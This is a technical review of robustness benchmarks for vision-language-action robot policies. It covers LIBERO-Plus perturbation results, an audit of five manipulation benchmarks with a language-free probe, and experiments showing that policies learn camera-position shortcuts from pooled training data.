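LIBERO-Plus tested OpenVLA-OFT on all fifteen pairs of six factors, excluding instructions, with 2,000 trials per condition. The policy's success rate was 57.3% with only a moved camera and 85.75% with only a new background. If the two effects were independent, the rate with both changes would be 50.6%, taking 97.1% as the unperturbed rate. The actual rate was 37.7%, and Δ is about −0.016. The lowest rate, 19.05%, came from combining a moved camera with a changed robot start, but independent effects would already bring that rate down to 23.1%.

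All fifteen pairs fall 3 to 13 points below the prediction, and would still fall below it if the unperturbed rate were 100%. Twelve of the shortfalls are significant at the 5% level under the paper's significance test.

Fei and colleagues call generalization "intrinsically non-decomposable" and attribute this to entangled internal representations. A simpler mechanism, errors adding up, would also produce negative values. Suppose a grasp tolerates two centimeters of error and each change adds one and a half. The grasp still works after either change alone, but the gripper misses when both are made. Whatever the cause, multiplying the separate scores overestimates how well this policy does when several things change. The experiment covers only one policy, so the size of the overestimate may differ for others.

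### Scores in 2026

The official protocol is zero-shot: a policy trains on LIBERO's original demonstrations and encounters the changed scenes only at test time. Not every published score follows it. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) excludes a rival, UniWAM, because its developers had fine-tuned the tested version on LIBERO-Plus. That paper introduces E2EWAM, a world-action model, which is a policy that learns to predict both how the scene will change and what to do. The scores for VLA-JEPA, AVA-VLA and X-VLA in the table below also come from that paper.

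*Faster-WAM* (2026) describes another world-action model. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowMem, which reuses stored internal computations from earlier successes, and compares it with MergeVLA. DILL comes from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026). The figure for π0.5 is from a rerun in *DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

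| Policy | Robot data in the final training stage | LIBERO-Plus total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| E2EWAM | LIBERO only | 84.5 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO only | 84.3 |
| VLA-JEPA | LIBERO only | 79.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, further trained | LIBERO and perturbed scenes | 79.5 |
| Faster-WAM | LIBERO only | 78.3 |
| FlowMem | LIBERO only | 77.3 |
| AVA-VLA | LIBERO only | 74.7 |
| MergeVLA | LIBERO only | 72.0 |
| X-VLA | LIBERO only | 71.4 |
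| w²VLA | LIBERO only, with target outlines supplied | 69.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO only | 69.6 |
| DILL | LIBERO only | 50.8 |

Two higher scores are harder to compare with those in the table. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% after training on "the official demonstrations", presumably LIBERO's own. The figures in *Flex-π* (2026) imply about 88.6%, which is comparable only if the model was trained on unperturbed scenes.

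The best policies have improved most on the changes that the 2025 policies handled worst. In the rerun by Li, Kang and colleagues, π0 scored 17.0% when the camera moved and 7.5% when the robot's start changed, while π0.5 scored 71.9% and 74.0%. Neither had trained on LIBERO-Plus scenes. But "LIBERO only" describes only the last stage of training, and Tsagkas and colleagues credit π0.5's advantage to the variety of viewpoints and robots in its earlier training. The amount of data alone would not explain the advantage, since π0 had also trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data.

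π0.5's 86.7% on layout in that rerun does not contradict its failures in LIBERO-PRO. It can follow a target that moves a little, and LIBERO-Plus never puts another object in the target's place.

Training on perturbed scenes also helps, but narrowly. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 replayed demonstrations. It scored 92.8% on the camera test, compared with 55.6% for a version trained on all four ordinary suites, but only 30.3% on the robot-start test, compared with 21.7%. The training data contained new camera angles but no new starting poses. The camera test was also easy for this model, because the test angles were only 5° away from those in training.

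Standard LIBERO scores would not have predicted the ranking on LIBERO-Plus. Faster-WAM and its predecessor Fast-WAM use the same pretrained video model and do about equally well on LIBERO, but *Faster-WAM* reports a 26.8-point gap between them on LIBERO-Plus. Total scores also don't show which kinds of change a policy handles well. DILL's total is low mainly because of changes to the instructions and the robot's start, but it is much less brittle than older policies under visual changes.

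Later tests have not reproduced one of the original reference scores. Fei and colleagues gave π0 79.0% under image noise on the final benchmark. Li, Kang and colleagues got 18.7% with the released model, and they cite independent evaluations that found between 16% and 20%. The benchmark's maintainers are checking where the original number came from. The lower noise score reduces π0's total from 53.6% to 46.8%, but comparison tables published in 2026 still list 53.6%. It also weakens Fei and colleagues' suggestion that diverse training made π0 robust, because noise was one of the factors on which π0 had scored best.

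In the rerun, most of the other scores were within a few points of the published ones, including π0's low scores with a moved camera or a changed robot start. OpenVLA's scores differed more, rising from a published 23.0% to 37.5% on instructions and from 28.5% to 42.2% on layout.

### Other suites and how they combine changes

THE COLOSSEUM (2024) was an early suite of this kind. It has 20 tasks and changes the objects, background, lighting and camera, but not the robot's start, the instruction or the image noise. It also adds distractors, but places them where the arm doesn't have to avoid them.

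*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* (ICML 2026) introduced LIBERO-Gen, which groups tests by their relation to the training data instead of by the factor changed. The first level stays within the range of training, the second tests new combinations of familiar elements (compositional generalization), and the third tests new domains. π0.5 was the strongest policy, with 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations. A low score on new combinations is harder to excuse than one at a 75° camera angle, because every element is familiar.

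*LIBERO-X*, presented by Wang, Zhang and colleagues at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, applies its changes in five cumulative levels. Level 1 shifts objects slightly, and Level 2 spreads them as widely as the surrounding objects allow. Level 3 swaps targets with other objects and adds irrelevant ones. Level 4 changes colors, textures and sizes and introduces unseen objects, and Level 5 rewords the instruction. The camera and the robot's start stay fixed at every level.

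| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.2 | 53.2 | 36.0 | 24.1 | 18.0 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 43.3 | 32.9 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| π0 | 29.4 | 21.9 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |

Wang and colleagues call the final drop modest, at 3.3 points on average over their five policies. But the average success rate is only 11.5% by Level 4, so rewording removes 28% of the remaining successes, compared with 25% for spreading the objects out at Level 2. In a cumulative test, point drops understate the effect of later changes because few successes remain by then.

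They also take the low scores at Level 1 as a sign that LIBERO's near-perfect results hide weaknesses. That comparison is shaky because they train on about four demonstrations per task (2,520 across 600 tasks), while LIBERO has 50 per task. They also stop each episode at 1.1 times the average human duration, and they found that longer limits raise success.

Their test of the LIBERO-Plus training data has a similar problem. OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.9% at Level 1 after training on that data and 29.0% after training on theirs. They attribute the gap to more varied motions. But the second version had also been trained in their scenes and on their tasks, which alone could account for much of the gap.

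Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, published in November, reach nearly the opposite ranking of factors from LIBERO-Plus. Their suite has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in four furnished rooms. They place 6 to 15 obstacles in the space the arm has to pass through. On top of that, they change three groups of things:

- **Visual:** lighting from 0.4 to 1.8 times normal, a slight blur, and image shifts of up to five pixels.
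- **Objects:** new surface materials and textures, unseen obstacles and unseen targets.
- **Instructions:** 50 rewrites per task, of five kinds.

They test these changes one by one and also combine all the visual changes and all the object changes, in both clean and cluttered scenes. Clutter lowered π0.5's success rate from 70% to 61%. On a subset of twelve tasks, rewritten instructions lowered its score by seven points, object changes had no effect, and visual changes appeared to raise it by four points. They suspect the rise is partly due to chance.

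Training explains part of the contrast with LIBERO-Plus, because these policies had been trained with clutter and with 20 wordings of each instruction. When Li, Eret and colleagues trained π0.5 on clean scenes only, it succeeded in 71.2% of clean episodes and 23.8% of cluttered ones. With the same number of demonstrations split between clean and cluttered scenes, it succeeded in 77.9% of clean episodes and 50.2% of cluttered ones.

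The size of the changes matters too. The two results on visual changes are compatible because a five-pixel shift only imitates a vibrating camera, while LIBERO-Plus moves the camera to another side of the table. The results on clutter are also compatible, because an extra object requires a new motion only if it is in the arm's path.

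## An audit of five benchmarks with a small probe and redrawn layouts

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus make LIBERO's test scenes harder and measure how often policies still succeed. In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues audited LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 to see whether the original scores were evidence of ability. They write that the ideal check would be to train many policies on the same demonstrations and compare their ranking on a benchmark with their ranking on representative real-world tasks. They call this impractical because researchers have not agreed on such tasks and retraining every policy would cost too much, so they used four cheaper checks.

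Published averages alone were enough to prove that a claimed new record was a statistically significant improvement in only 19.8% of cases on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other claims may still be true, but averages leave out the episode-by-episode results that could confirm or refute them.

The other three checks concern what a policy needs in order to score well.

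### A policy that cannot read

The audit's probe is a deliberately simple policy with 0.09 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of OpenVLA. It joins DINOv2, a pretrained image network, to a small network that outputs actions, and it has no language encoder and no pretraining on robot data. On LIBERO it receives the robot's state and the usual images from the third-person and wrist cameras, but a task number replaces the instruction. The number selects a learned vector that starts out random, so it carries no information about what any word means. The policy cannot take on a new task because a new instruction has no number.

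The table compares the probe with the best published policies at the time, leaving out those that had trained further by reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Test | Probe | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO | Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO | Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO | Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN | Three training desks, a fourth for the test | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
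| RoboTwin 2.0 | Clean scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Randomized scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 24 kitchen tasks | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | Four tasks | 0.0% | 97.9% |

The probe comes within one point of the record on three LIBERO suites but falls 6.4 points short on Long, where OpenVLA had scored only 53.7%.

These are the probe's best scores from several stages of training, which Jiang and colleagues selected using the test itself. They consider it a weakness of the benchmark that any entrant can do the same, because LIBERO has no separate validation set. Without the selection, the probe scores 98.2%, 99.4%, 94.8% and 88.0%. Only the Object score is within a point of the record, and Goal is 4.7 points short. The probe still averages 95.1%, but it needs the selection to nearly match the best policies.

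On CALVIN, the probe beats RoboFlamingo, a widely cited VLA that completes 2.48 tasks, but is far behind the record. Jiang and colleagues overstate this result when they write in their discussion that the probe matches the state of the art.

The probe cannot read or attempt a new task, yet it averages about 97% on LIBERO, so a high LIBERO score does not show general manipulation ability. A high score does not show that the ability is absent either, since a capable policy would also score well. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a written driving test that people can pass by memorizing the answer key, where passing is no evidence of driving ability, though many who pass can drive. A low score is still informative, because a capable policy trained on the demonstrations should not fail half of these tasks.

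The result also doesn't show whether the probe relies on memorized positions, since it may well use its two cameras to find the objects. *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, by Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, tested a controller that has no camera. It takes the task number, looks up the average official positions of the soup can and the basket, and runs a scripted pick-and-place at those positions. It succeeded in 25 of 30 episodes of LIBERO's soup task. The task file allows the can to start anywhere in a five-centimeter square, but the can is at the center in all 50 official starting states.

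When Allada and colleagues drew the can's position from the whole square, the lookup succeeded in only 10 of 30 episodes. The same controller succeeded in all 30 when they gave it the true positions, so the new positions did not make the can harder to grasp. The experiment shows that a controller can pass the official version of this task most of the time without observing the can's position, but it covers only one task and does not establish that any trained policy works this way.

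### What the probe's failures mean

The probe's low scores on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa are a good sign for those benchmarks, which vary their scenes much more than LIBERO does. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is absent there. That conclusion safely holds only for policies like this probe, because a more skillful policy could exploit a shortcut that the probe cannot.

*ManipScope* (Li, Li et al., 2026) found a shortcut of this kind in RoboTwin 2.0. Two of its tasks involve a red, a green and a blue block, and the demonstrations always handle the red block first. Five policies that complete these tasks almost every time received a new instruction, "Pick up the blue block." In 100 runs, the blue block never moved first, and the red block moved first in 99. On one of the two tasks, which asks for the blocks in color order, four of the five policies usually went on to complete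 the original task.

The probe succeeds in only 44% and 28% of clean-scene episodes of those two tasks, probably because it lacks the skill to sort and stack blocks reliably. Its lack of language is unlikely to be the reason, since policies that ignore the content of the instruction succeed nearly every time. The probe's score therefore cannot show whether RoboTwin 2.0 requires a policy to understand instructions.

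π0.5, trained on the same demonstrations, moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 runs. The demonstrations permit the shortcut but do not force a policy to take it.

### Redrawing the blocks on CALVIN

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can fit a test too closely. It can fit the narrow range of conditions from which the test states come (distribution overfitting) or the particular states in the official test (sample overfitting). They checked for distribution overfitting by redrawing the test conditions from the wider training range, and for sample overfitting by redrawing them from the test's own range.

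On CALVIN, Jiang and colleagues replaced the official test's fixed block poses with poses drawn from the training range. They kept everything else the same, including the desk and the 1,000 chains of instructions. GR-1, in the table below, is an older policy that learned partly from video.

| Policy | Tasks completed, official poses | Tasks completed, redrawn poses | Full chains, official | Full chains, redrawn |
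|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 70.9% | 45.9% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 43.1% | 29.6% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 20.9% | 14.5% |

The drops are much larger than chance would explain. For X-VLA, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.89 to 1.16 tasks. Its official score is also reproducible, as *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) reports 4.18 from a separate run.

Jiang and colleagues write that later policies show greater drops, which is true of the totals but partly reflects how CALVIN keeps score. The score counts consecutive successes, so an early failure costs all the later tasks in the chain. If a policy succeeds at each task with probability p, it completes on average

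p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵

tasks. Solving for p gives a fall from about 0.94 to 0.85 for X-VLA, from 0.86 to 0.78 for GR-1 and from 0.76 to 0.69 for RoboFlamingo. Each policy loses seven to nine points per task, and each loses between 21% and 25% of its completed tasks. This is only weak evidence that newer policies have overfitted more.

The cause of the drops is also uncertain. Simple layout memorization explains them poorly, because the blocks stood in many places during training and the policies never trained on the test desk. Developers may have tuned their designs against the same fixed poses for years, which Jiang and colleagues call creeping overfitting. Or the official poses may be easier, for example because the blocks are farther apart. A controller that knows the true positions, like the one Allada and colleagues used, could help separate these explanations, but Jiang and colleagues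 report no such control. In either case, the official score overstates how well these policies do across the block positions covered in training.

The test includes only three policies. Reproducing a published score takes both the policy's weights and the original evaluation script, and most developers do not release both.

### Three changes to a stacking task

In SimplerEnv's stacking task, a simulated WidowX arm must put a green block on a yellow one, starting from one of 24 fixed states. Jiang and colleagues ran four policies on the official task and on three altered versions, with 288 episodes each time. The first version changed the instruction to yellow on green. The second started both blocks on support blocks instead of on the table. The third redrew the blocks' positions and the arm's starting pose. The success rates are in percent.

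| Version of the task | CogACT-Base | InternVLA-M1 | X-VLA | Dexbotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 20.8 | 25.3 | 59.7 | 44.8 |
| Reversed instruction | 9.7 | 16.0 | 53.1 | 47.6 |
| Raised blocks | 22.2 | 20.8 | 31.3 | 27.4 |
| Redrawn positions and arm | 10.8 | 16.0 | 55.6 | 38.9 |

Only six of the twelve differences are statistically clear drops. The two weaker policies did worse both with the reversed instruction and with the redrawn positions, and the two stronger ones did worse with the raised blocks. Even these six are less certain than the reported intervals suggest, because the intervals were calculated as if 12 repeats of the same official starting state were independent episodes.

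Redrawing the positions comes closest to testing layout memorization. It reduced CogACT-Base's successes by about half and InternVLA-M1's by more than a third, but the drops for X-VLA and Dexbotic could be due to chance.

For the raised blocks, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so a policy may act as if every block sits on the table. That would be a shortcut, but the training data might not cover raised blocks. The standard training set, BridgeData V2, contains 53,192 demonstrations on a real robot. Of these, 41 ask for green on yellow and 30 for yellow on green, so the reversed instruction is about as familiar as the official one. For raised blocks, the evidence of coverage comes from word counts, such as 282 instructions that mention a tower. A person can build a tower from blocks that all start on the table, so those demonstrations need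 not show an arm picking up a raised block. The largest drops in the results table could therefore still be due to weak generalization.

### New samples from the same range

To test for sample overfitting, Jiang and colleagues used LIBERO's own generator to draw fresh starting states and ran 10,000 episodes with each of three recent VLAs. Spatial Forcing went from 97.8% to 97.2%, SimVLA from 97.3% to 97.6% and π0.5 from 97.6% to 97.4%. On CALVIN, two fresh sets of instruction chains changed the scores of X-VLA, GR-1 and RoboFlamingo by at most 0.11 tasks.

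Changes this small are within the noise of rerunning a test. Jiang and colleagues ran the same LIBERO episode on two computers with different processors. A tiny difference in the simulator's first step reached the camera images at step 54 and the arm's commands at step 58, and by step 88 it had changed the episode's end time.

The policies therefore fit the narrow range that the official starting states come from, rather than memorizing the states themselves. This is little reassurance for LIBERO, because its training demonstrations come from nearly the same range. π0.5 kept its score on newly drawn states but lost most of its successes when LIBERO-PRO swapped objects' positions.

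### Training data placed next to the test

SimplerEnv does not limit what a policy may train on, so a high score does not necessarily show that the policy can transfer what it learned on real robots to a simulation.

Jiang and colleagues used this freedom to generate 120 scripted demonstrations in the simulator for each of four tasks, five around each official starting state. They shifted the objects by only about 2.5 millimeters and turned them by up to 15 degrees. They then trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task, with no robot pretraining. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 test episodes, or 94.8%. X-VLA, with 0.9 billion parameters and broad pretraining, had a reported score of 92 of 96. The larger probe, which was trained on BridgeData V2 and used a pretrained text encoder for the instruction, succeeded in none.

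Jiang and colleagues adjusted the demonstration generator to get a high-scoring policy, so the 94.8% shows what is possible and is not an unbiased estimate. They claim that the score cannot distinguish a policy that transfers from one trained on layouts within millimeters of the test layouts. They do not suggest that X-VLA earned its score by training that close to the test. They propose that SimplerEnv either restrict the training data or require entrants to report how close their data come to the test.

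The audit did not apply this check to the other four benchmarks, where the official training data already cover the test conditions or come close. LIBERO gives every entrant demonstrations within a few centimeters of the test layouts, which these small policies needed a special generator to get.

### What a drop under perturbation proves

Jiang and colleagues object that a drop in performance on LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-Plus "might be the result of weak generalization", because both suites test conditions outside the training data. They are right if success rates are the only evidence.

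In their discussion, Jiang and colleagues cite both suites as evidence that a high score in a narrow test does not carry over to broad variation. The drop in scores supports that claim, whatever caused it. But it cannot establish the stronger claim by Zhou and colleagues that the original scores came from rote memorization.

The best support for the stronger claim comes from what the arm did rather than how often it succeeded. In LIBERO-PRO, it reached for an object that was no longer there. When Fei and colleagues named a new target but left the scene unchanged, it usually fetched the old one. Weak generalization would explain why a policy fails an unfamiliar test, but not why it competently performs the original task instead. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) measures this behavior with LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps LIBERO's layouts but asks for other feasible tasks. It labels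 behavior "Faithful" if the policy does the requested task and "Biased" if it does the original one.

A critic could object that a new request is also outside the training data, so the policy's response may be arbitrary. Li, Li and colleagues therefore calculate how random choice would score. They replay one starting state k times, each time asking for a different one of k objects. A policy that chose at random would get all k requests right with probability (1/k)ᵏ, which is 1/4 for two objects and 1/27 for three. A policy that always chose the same object would never get them all right.

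Ten policies followed every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 starting states across the ten test scenes, whereas random choice would do so in 16%. In 68% of the states, the policies moved the same object first whatever the instruction, compared with 33% for random choice. A general-purpose GPT-6 agent followed every instruction in 44 of 50 states, so the requests were feasible. The policies did worse than chance because they had a fixed preference for which object to move, and the blue-block runs showed the same preference in scenes taken straight from training.

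A test is not unfair just because it goes outside the training range. *ΔWAM* reports 96.2% success on the LIBERO-Plus tasks that change the robot's starting state, after fine-tuning on the official demonstrations and without large-scale pretraining on robot data. Some policies can generalize that far, so failure on these tasks is evidence of a limitation in the policy.

Redrawing within the training range avoids the problem of unfamiliar positions, but on LIBERO that range is too narrow to expose a memorized layout. The kinds of test therefore support different claims:

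| Test | What a drop or wrong choice supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh states from the test's own range | The policy fitted the official test states | How it does anywhere else |
| Conditions redrawn from the training range | The official score overstates success in familiar conditions | Whether the new conditions are harder |
| Conditions beyond the training range | The official score does not carry over to those conditions | Whether the cause is memorization or weak generalization |
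| A record of which object or place the arm goes to | The policy follows a habit instead of the request or the object's position | How common the habit is in other scenes |

On LIBERO, a convincing case for layout memorization needs both of the last two tests, and that evidence exists for several policies. On CALVIN, Jiang and colleagues have shown that the official scores are inflated, but showing that memorized positions are the reason would require recording where the arm goes when the blocks move.

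## Camera position as a shortcut in pooled robot data

LIBERO's demonstrations come from one source, but developers of general-purpose policies train on much larger collections. One of the largest, Open X-Embodiment, pools over a million episodes from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that pooling creates a new shortcut. Each laboratory records its own tasks with its own cameras, so the look of a scene can be enough to predict the task.

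In their opening example, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in SimplerEnv. That task occurs in BridgeData V2, but the simulated scene resembled another part of the collection, Google's RT-1 dataset. All three policies went to pick up a coke can, a task that occurs only in RT-1. The scene, rather than the instruction, therefore determined which learned task the policies attempted.

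The example doesn't show which part of the scene was responsible, because the two datasets differ in robot, table and camera. Xing and colleagues measured how varied the pooled data are, then tested the camera separately.

### Little variety within datasets, little overlap between them

They analyzed 27 sub-datasets that the developers of several policies had used for training. Pretrained image networks converted the first image of each episode into a list of numbers, and the diversity of a sub-dataset was then

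1 / average of exp(−t‖x − y‖²)

where x and y are the lists for two random episodes and t sets how similar two images must be to count as close. The value is 1 if all the images are identical, and it rises as they spread out. The same calculation on pairs from different sub-datasets measures how far apart the sub-datasets are.

Every sub-dataset was much less varied than standard image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a robot dataset designed for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude. When Xing and colleagues plotted images from both groups, the sub-datasets barely overlapped, whereas the image collections were intermingled. Of 182,158 different task instructions, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset. Among the 27 sub-datasets, only 13 of the 351 pairs (3.7%) shared any instruction.

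ImageNet is a demanding comparison because it includes subjects, such as birds, that a tabletop robot's training data doesn't need to cover. The instruction count may also understate the overlap if it treats "pick up the can" and "grab the can" as different tasks. Xing and colleagues found that instructions from different sub-datasets are fairly similar in meaning.

Whether low variety is harmful depends on whether the view changes together with the task, and three of the sub-datasets differ in this respect. In Language Table, the lighting changes occasionally, but independently of the task. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people moved background objects over the weeks while the tasks also changed, so some backgrounds are correlated with certain tasks. CMU Stretch has separate scenes for separate tasks, so the scene is almost enough to identify the task.

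### A formula for two laboratories

Let u stand for what should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for what should not, such as the camera position. The entropy H of a factor measures its variety in bits. A factor with n equally common values has an entropy of log₂ n, so four equally common cameras have two bits. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that knowing v reveals about u. Xing and colleagues normalize it as

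2 I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)]

which is 0 when the two factors are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

Now suppose two laboratories contribute equal amounts of data and have no tasks or camera positions in common. Within each laboratory, the choice of camera is independent of the task. The camera position then reveals which laboratory an episode came from and nothing else, so I(u, v) is exactly one bit. Pooling also adds that one bit to the average variety of each factor:

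H(u) = [H(u₁) + H(u₂)] / 2 + 1

and likewise for v. Substituting these into the definition gives

normalized mutual information = 4 / (C + 4)

where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), the sum of the entropies within the two sub-datasets. Here are three cases.

| Each laboratory has | C | Normalized mutual information | What the camera position reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one camera position | 0 bits | 1 | The task |
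| Four tasks, four camera positions | 8 bits | 1/3 | Which four of the eight tasks are possible |
| One task, sixteen camera positions | 8 bits | 1/3 | The task |

The second case illustrates what Xing and colleagues have in mind. A policy that uses only the camera position has a one-in-four chance of picking the right task, so training rewards it for using the instruction as well. The third case has the same value of C, but the camera position still determines the task completely. The formula treats task variety and camera variety as interchangeable, although they affect the shortcut differently. More cameras may make the shortcut harder to learn, but the formula doesn't describe training.

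Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the association for laboratories that share some tasks or cameras. The limit falls to zero when both laboratories use all the same tasks and cameras, which is wrong if they use them at different rates. Suppose one laboratory records the soup task 90% of the time and independently uses the left camera 90% of the time, while the other does each only 10% of the time. They share every task and camera, but in the pooled data 82% of the episodes from the left camera are soup episodes, and the normalized mutual information is about 0.32, not zero. Overlap generally weakens the association, but a few shared demonstrations may not weaken it much.

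Policies may follow the image instead of the instruction because sub-datasets in Open X-Embodiment differ greatly in their images but little in their instructions. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, doubling the distance between two sub-datasets along a feature roughly doubles the weight that feature gains in the first training step. Such a model would learn to use the image before the instruction. VLAs are not linear and don't start from zero, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

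### Pairing cameras with bowl positions

For a controlled test, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO's Spatial suite with one of the two bowls removed, so the ten tasks differ only in where the remaining bowl starts and in the matching instruction. They made two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own bowl positions, and trained a policy on both. At test time, they showed the policy each sub-dataset's bowl positions from the other's camera angles.

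People watched the videos and scored each episode 1 if the arm did the task associated with the camera angle, 0 if it tried to do the requested task, and 0.5 if its behavior was unclear. With only one bowl in the scene, an arm that follows the camera angle reaches for an empty place, so this behavior is a form of layout memorization.

The experiments tested π0, the small VLA MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which takes images but no instruction. When the two sub-datasets had narrow camera ranges that were far apart, every policy relied on the shortcut and never succeeded on swapped pairings. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance and eventually raised success above zero. More bowl positions per sub-dataset also helped, except for Diffusion Policy, which has no instruction to indicate which features matter. The policies usually abandoned the shortcut before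 they started to succeed, so a policy can make progress while its success rate is still zero.

Wider camera ranges may also have helped for a second reason. Xing and colleagues kept the centers of the ranges fixed, so widening them also narrowed the gap between them. This brought the training cameras for each bowl position closer to the test camera, which would help any policy that tolerates small changes of view. They also chose the camera angles to capture the point at which policies stop relying on the shortcut. The experiments therefore show which changes help, but not how often policies would rely on such a shortcut in ordinary data.

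Adding viewpoints to a dataset can also lead a policy to rely on them more. With ten tasks and two viewpoints, each viewpoint accompanied five tasks, and MiniVLA had some success when tested with the pairings swapped. When Xing and colleagues used ten viewpoints, one per task, its success in the same test fell to zero. The ten viewpoints were more strongly correlated with the tasks, as normalized mutual information shows. Ten equally common tasks have an entropy of 3.32 bits. Knowing which of two viewpoints was used provides one of those bits, for a normalized value of 2 / (3.32 + 1), or 0.46. Knowing which of ten was used provides all 3.32 bits, and the value is 1.

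### A third object on a real robot

The real-robot test used a small arm, two cameras and π0. Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. After training on these demonstrations, π0 often picked the bag that had been paired with the camera view instead of the one named in the instruction.

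They tried two remedies. The first added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The second used an image generator, ZeroNVS, to redraw each picture in the existing demonstrations as if the other camera had taken it.

| Training data | Shortcut score, swapped pairings | Success, swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
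| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The result for the third object is striking because the new demonstrations never show either bag from its missing viewpoint. In them, only the camera position changes while the task stays the same, and π0 generalized from this to the two bags.

The test was small, with ten trials per condition, so the three success rates probably stand for 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. The gain from the third object is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over synthetic viewpoints could be. Adding the third object also added demonstrations, and the test did not compare this with adding the same amount of data from a single camera.

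Xing and colleagues also cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background and pasted in the other sub-dataset's object. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in SimplerEnv. They did not measure task success in the simulated test.

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that none of these experiments identifies the shortcuts that large policies learn from Open X-Embodiment as a whole. They built the camera shortcut into small datasets, where it was perfectly reliable. In the full collection, a policy could use the robot's appearance, the table, the lighting or some combination, and nobody has ranked these. Xing and colleagues also couldn't measure how much object positions vary in the collection, which is half of what the formula requires.

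### The same data, different policies

In follow-up work, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, 2026) found that the data alone do not determine whether a policy takes the shortcut. They trained several VLAs on two LIBERO Spatial tasks, each with its own camera position. They counted an episode as following the camera if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl location. The results below are for the largest difference between the two cameras, averaged over three training runs.

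| Policy | Success, trained pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Followed the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% |

SmolVLA is much smaller than π0, so size does not explain its resistance to the shortcut. Replacing its vision-language model made it follow the camera in nearly half of the episodes. The replacement that scored best on general vision-language benchmarks also produced a policy with a high shortcut rate.

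SmolVLA never went for the wrong bowl but succeeded only 10% of the time, a clear case of weak generalization. It did follow shortcuts in a real-robot experiment by Gerigk and colleagues, which paired each task with a cup color and a background. When these cues were swapped, SmolVLA followed them in 27.5% of episodes.

The result for π0.5 is the most surprising. It is one of the better policies on LIBERO-Plus when the camera moves, and Xing and colleagues had cited it as an example of a policy whose developers largely avoided Open X-Embodiment in favor of more carefully controlled data. It still learned the shortcut here. A policy can cope with an unfamiliar camera position when the position is irrelevant, and still rely on camera position after further training on data where it predicts the task.

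Gerigk and colleagues looked for the difference inside the networks by blocking the action-generating part's access to the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. In the three models they examined, image information in the early layers pushed the action toward the task associated with the camera. Later layers in SmolVLA used the instruction to correct this, but the correction was weak or absent in π0.

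Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the image features, and trains the image pathway to make those predictions fail. This makes the instruction a more reliable guide to the task than the image. π0 stopped using camera position to choose the task, and its success on swapped pairings rose from 0% to 48%. π0.5 improved in two of three training runs, but its average success on the trained pairings fell from 66% to 45%. SmolVLA's success on swapped pairings rose from 10% to 73%, although it had no measured shortcut to remove, so the method must also have some other effect. These gains are somewhat optimistic because Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength partly based on results on swapped pairings.

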